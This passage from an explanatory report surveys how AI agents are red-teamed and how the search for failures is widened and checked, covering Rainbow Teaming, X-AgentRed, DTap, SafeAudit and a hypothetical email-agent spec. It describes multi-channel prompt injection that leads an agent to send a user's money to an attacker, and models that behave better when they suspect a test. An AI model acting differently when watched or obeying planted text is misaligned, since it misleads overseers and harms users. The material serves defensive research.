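Suppose developers used the second experiment to lower the share of scenarios that Mythos 5.2 takes for tests from 96% to 50%. If suspecting a test makes no difference to its behaviour, the model would still use outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios. In the worst case calculated above, the rate would rise to about 39%, the same as for Mythos 5. But changing a model's activations can also damage its abilities or produce states that never occur in use, so the developers would need to apply other changes of the same size for comparison.

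Evidence from real use avoids that problem but has others. Serious misbehaviour is rare in real use, and a capable model may hide it. A model that suspects any situation could be a test may also behave well for the wrong reason, and it would be safe for as long as it remained suspicious.

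## How can a search space be widened and checked?

To catch habits like the paint-smelling mouse's, designers have to search more kinds of situations than they can list. They also need ways to find out what the wider search misses.

### Searching for variety on purpose

An attacker that earns rewards only for success tends to repeat whatever works. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, counter this with an archive in the form of a grid. One side lists ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other lists ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. A step of the search goes as follows:

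1. The program takes a prompt from one cell and chooses another cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell.
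4. The prompt that produced the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

The search found more successful attacks than a version that wrote every prompt from scratch, because a prompt about fraud may need only a few changes to become one about hacking. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked on Llama 2-chat 7B. Removing the similarity check raised the figure to 99% but made the prompts much more alike, so a higher success rate can indicate a narrower search.

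The archive's categories now act as the specification. The search works on every cell, but a prompt that makes an agent delete the wrong files has no cell to go in. Projects also reuse categories from earlier work. Samvelyan and colleagues based their risk categories on those of Llama Guard, a safety classifier that they also used to measure success. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) takes its risk categories from Llama Guard and its styles from Rainbow Teaming. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of red-teamers, found that they often inherited definitions of harm from older datasets and looked for diversity only within those categories. Two projects with different search methods can therefore miss nearly the same failures.

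Designers could drop the grid and reward the attacker for novelty, but *AutoPI* (2026) cites evidence that trained attackers tend to exploit the measure of diversity. They could also let testers describe any goal in words. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), a large language model turns a goal, such as getting a chatbot to write malware, into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a marking scheme. A smaller model then writes attacks and learns from their marks.

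The researchers tested this attacker on goals absent from its training, using separate detection programs instead of the marking schemes. Training raised its success rate from 34% to 85% on familiar goals, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar ones. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on unfamiliar goals. The attacker had learned something general, but much less than its results on familiar goals suggested.

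On some unfamiliar goals, every version scored zero because the large model had changed the goal while elaborating it. As a result, the attacker pursued a different goal from the one the detection program checked for. The specification in this method consists of the goal descriptions and another model's interpretation of them, and somebody still has to think of each goal.

### Combining tools and services

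Other projects search for two kinds of failure that GPT-Red misses: attacks split between several places, and harm with no attacker present.

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for harmless requests that lead to harm. A model describes each of 914 tools in 30 simulated services by what the tool requires, what it changes and what harm it could do. The model draws an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first can supply something the second requires, such as from creating a document to sharing it. The search starts from a tool that could cause a chosen harm and follows the arrows backwards at random. The model then writes a harmless request and a starting situation to fit the resulting path.

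The arrows reduce the search space to a manageable size. If any of the 914 tools could come before any other, there would be 914⁴ (about 700 billion) ways to choose the four steps before a given last step. The graph has 29,367 arrows, about 32 per tool. If every tool had 32 arrows leading to it, there would be 32⁴ (about a million) ways.

In one scenario, a user asked an agent to sort out a disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent caused harm through a combination of steps. It collected the customer's address, payment records and internal notes, then posted them in a channel that an outside collections company could read.

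Jung and colleagues generated 250 scenarios for each of four target models. On average, 19.2% ended in harm, compared with 10.5% and 2.7% for two earlier methods. The agents also used 41.5% of the tools at least once, compared with 13.9% and 23.7%. The researchers caution that this measures structural variety and doesn't count distinct causes. Fifty different paths might all exploit the same weakness, such as not checking who can read a channel. The harm rate also depends on how the judge models' verdicts are combined. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 19.6% when two judges had to agree, but would have been 50.0% if either judge's verdict had been enough.

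Here the specification is in the graph and its ten types of harm. If the model that describes the tools fails to note that a calendar entry can reveal a patient's illness, no search for leaks will start from the calendar.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) widens the agent's surroundings instead. It provides more than 50 simulated copies of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack, covering 14 domains. A program can reset each copy to any chosen state, so an attacker can revise an attack and retry it under the same conditions. Another program determines whether an attack worked by checking what happened in the simulation, such as whether money moved.

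The attacker can also plant text in several places at once. In one attack, an email added a to-do item to change the user's emergency contact, a Slack message added another to pay a deposit to that contact, and a calendar note told the agent to work through the list. Each item looked like an ordinary chore, but together they led the agent to send the user's money to the attacker. For an OpenAI agent running GPT-5.2, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 50.1% of the time, compared with 65.6% for attacks that combined tool descriptions with planted content. These were different sets of attacks, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of combining them.

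Success also varied widely between domains. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran Sonnet 4.5, indirect attacks on it succeeded 56.0% of the time in coding and never in research. The researchers developed the attacks against another agent and replayed them unchanged, so an attacker that adapted to Claude Code would probably do better.

DTap's specification is its list of environments and the places in each where designers let the attacker plant text. The attacker's goals come from written policies, regulations and risks that experts foresaw. The list grows slowly, because the project took about 16,000 hours of expert work.

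### Environments that a language model writes

Having a language model write environments as code seems to avoid the limits of a list made by people, because code can describe almost anything and the model can write a new environment in minutes. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the policies as Python programs. In each round, the model proposed several changes to the latest environment, and the system kept the version on which the current mixture of policies did worst. Mazes that began as empty rooms came to include chains of locked doors and keys. ACCEL's edits, by contrast, could change only the parameters that somebody had listed.

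But a model with no restrictions can write environments that no agent could solve, as the adversary did when it walled off the goal. The researchers therefore limited it to ready-made functions that guarantee a solution, but these functions also restrict what it can build. The tests of generalization were fairly easy. The final mixture solved all the unfamiliar mazes, but these were simpler than the training mazes, and the newest policy alone did equally well. In an unfamiliar simulated town, the mixture scored 0.71 out of 1 at driving, compared with 0.62 for the newest policy.

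In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 working applications with 35,062 tools, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. This cost about $57 per 100 applications. Agents trained only in these applications did better on three outside benchmarks. But every task starts after the user has logged in, and the databases contain no login details. This is sensible because people usually handle logins themselves, but it means that an agent that would use a colleague's password to finish a task never has the chance.

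Other systems filter what the model writes. *SynthTools* (2025) removes tools that a model can't simulate reliably. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes OMNI-EPIC, which keeps the tasks that another model classifies as learnable and new. These filters make training more efficient, but an agent may behave worst when its tools are unreliable or its task can't be learned.

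Generating more environments doesn't solve the problem either. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gains from adding environments level off quickly unless the environments are diverse. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports better results than earlier projects that often used five times as many environments. Without intervention, a model also tends to return to familiar ideas, so Wang and colleagues had to cap the most common types of application. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) notes that models trained repeatedly on synthetic data gradually lose the rarest parts of the original distribution, which are the parts a search for rare failures most needs.

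Generating environments therefore loosens the specification but doesn't remove it. The search space still depends on the starting names, the permitted functions, the filters and the generating model's learned defaults. These are harder to inspect than a list of parameters, so designers have more reason to check the result.

### Holding out whole families of attacks

Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on 12 archives and then tested it in three ways.

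| Test | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from three other archives | 92% | 0.3% |
| PAIR, a different attack method | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search against the trained model | 92% | 39% |

The three other archives came from the same search method and used the same 100 cells. They show that the model had not just memorized its training prompts, but they don't show how it would handle a style of attack missing from the grid. PAIR tests that better because a different program generated the attacks, although few of them had worked even before the training. The new search shows that many failures remained inside the original grid, where an attacker that adapted to the trained model could find them.

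To test robustness beyond the training attacks, designers should hold out a whole family of attacks from training, such as every attack that uses a certain disguise, pursues a certain goal, arrives through a certain tool or takes place in a certain domain. OpenAI did this when it kept agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's injection training. Padmakumar and colleagues also changed the scoring method, which guards against an attacker that has only learned to score well with one judge.

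Thousands of attacks from five held-out families are evidence about only five families. If designers picked the five at random from a very long list, a model that would fail on 45% of the families on that list would still pass all five about 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. In practice, designers choose from the families they have thought of, so the result is even weaker evidence about the rest. A family also stops being a fair test once developers have seen the result and adjusted the training, so they need to keep some families in reserve.

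### Separate adversaries and human testers

A separately built adversary can show whether the original search stopped too early. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one adversary finds 40 distinct failures and another finds 30, with 20 in common. If the searches are independent and all failures are equally easy to find, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{40\times 30}{20}=60.$$

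Together the adversaries have found 50, so about ten remain.

But two language models are rarely independent. *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) cites evidence that different models produce very similar outputs. If both adversaries look in the same places, the large overlap in the failures they find makes the search seem more complete than it is. A small overlap is more informative, because it suggests that many failures remain to be found.

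People can add categories that nobody had listed. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that benchmarks test for harms already defined, whereas Microsoft's testers explore unfamiliar situations and help define new harms. People can also correct the automated judges. In Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity tests, the automated judge counted every attack as a success, while human experts agreed for between 80% and 94% of attacks, depending on the target model. Even when human testers find nothing, other testers or more time might reveal failures.

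People who only review a program's scenarios are much less likely to notice what is missing. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two reviewers rated 160 generated scenarios on their risk labels, realism and tools, and agreed 91.9% of the time on whether a scenario passed. Their review could catch an implausible scenario, but it didn't include looking for risks outside the 16 subcategories they were given.

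### Measuring coverage

The simplest measures of coverage count the cells an adversary has filled or the tools it has used. These counts can reveal neglected parts of a list, but they cannot show what the list leaves out or whether two attacks expose the same weakness.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, count remedies instead. Their method, SafeAudit, works as follows:

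1. A language model turns each unsafe case in an existing benchmark into a rule that would have prevented it.
2. The researchers reduce these to a short set of rules that makes the agent safe on the whole benchmark.
3. A language model writes new cases, varying the sequence of tools and the kind of user.
4. The agent attempts the new cases with the rules in its instructions. Any case that is still unsafe needs a remedy that the benchmark didn't supply.

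This fits the evidence that robustness to one attack carries over to another when the same response works against both. In one benchmark's email environment, an agent running GPT-4o-mini still acted unsafely in 56.4% of 500 new cases. In one of these, a user wanted the agent to reply to an invoice using the payment link in the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from another message, which may have been malicious.

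The rate for GPT-5 in the email environment was only 9.8%, partly because it applied the rules more broadly. SafeAudit therefore measures the agent as well as the benchmark. As the researchers tested more cases, the share left uncovered rose and then levelled off. This could mean that few kinds of failure remained or that the model writing the cases had run out of ideas. The researchers don't claim to measure absolute completeness, because the space of unsafe situations has no limit. (In principle, low probability estimation could also count failures that no search has found.)

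### An invented example: an email agent

Designers can at least write the specification down before training starts. The hypothetical declaration below describes adversarial training for an agent that reads an office worker's email, sends replies and manages the calendar.

| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| What the adversary may change | The sender's name, subject and text of up to three incoming emails, and one attachment |
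| Bounds | 500 words per email; one simulated working day; mailboxes of at most 200 messages; no access to colleagues' accounts, the address book or the user's standing instructions; the user's task must remain possible |
| Search method | A trained attacker fills a grid of five goals and six disguises, with 20 trial runs per attack; another adversary looks for harmless requests that the agent refuses |
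| Test for failure | A program checks whether the agent sent private data to anyone outside the address book, deleted mail, changed a forwarding rule or left a harmless task undone |
| Held-out families, used only in testing | Attacks through calendar invitations; emails that pretend to continue an old conversation; all attacks involving invoices |

Suppose that after training, attacks succeed 1% of the time for families used in training, 2% for false conversations and 30% for calendar invitations. The agent has probably learned to distrust emails but not text from outsiders in general. The designers could add invitations to the training, but they would then need to test the agent on another channel left out of training, such as comments in shared documents.

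Even perfect scores on every line would not rule out at least three failures. In one, a stranger exchanges friendly emails with the user for six weeks, ends up in the user's address book and then asks the agent for a list of salaries. The adversary has only one day, so it can't build up this trust. Even if it could, the test wouldn't count the leak, because the stranger's address would already be in the address book.

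The agent can also fail without an attacker. The user tells the agent to send Anna her contract, and the agent sends it to the wrong one of two Annas. Both are in the address book, so the program finds nothing wrong.

The agent may also have learned to be careful only in small, tidy mailboxes, and may behave worse in one with ten years of mail. The held-out tests wouldn't reveal this, because their mailboxes are small too.

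Each gap has a different remedy. Using larger mailboxes would mostly take more computing time. Covering the case of the patient stranger requires simulations that last for weeks and a test that takes into account who should see the salaries. The test for failure can catch the mistake with the two Annas only if it includes a record of which Anna the user meant.
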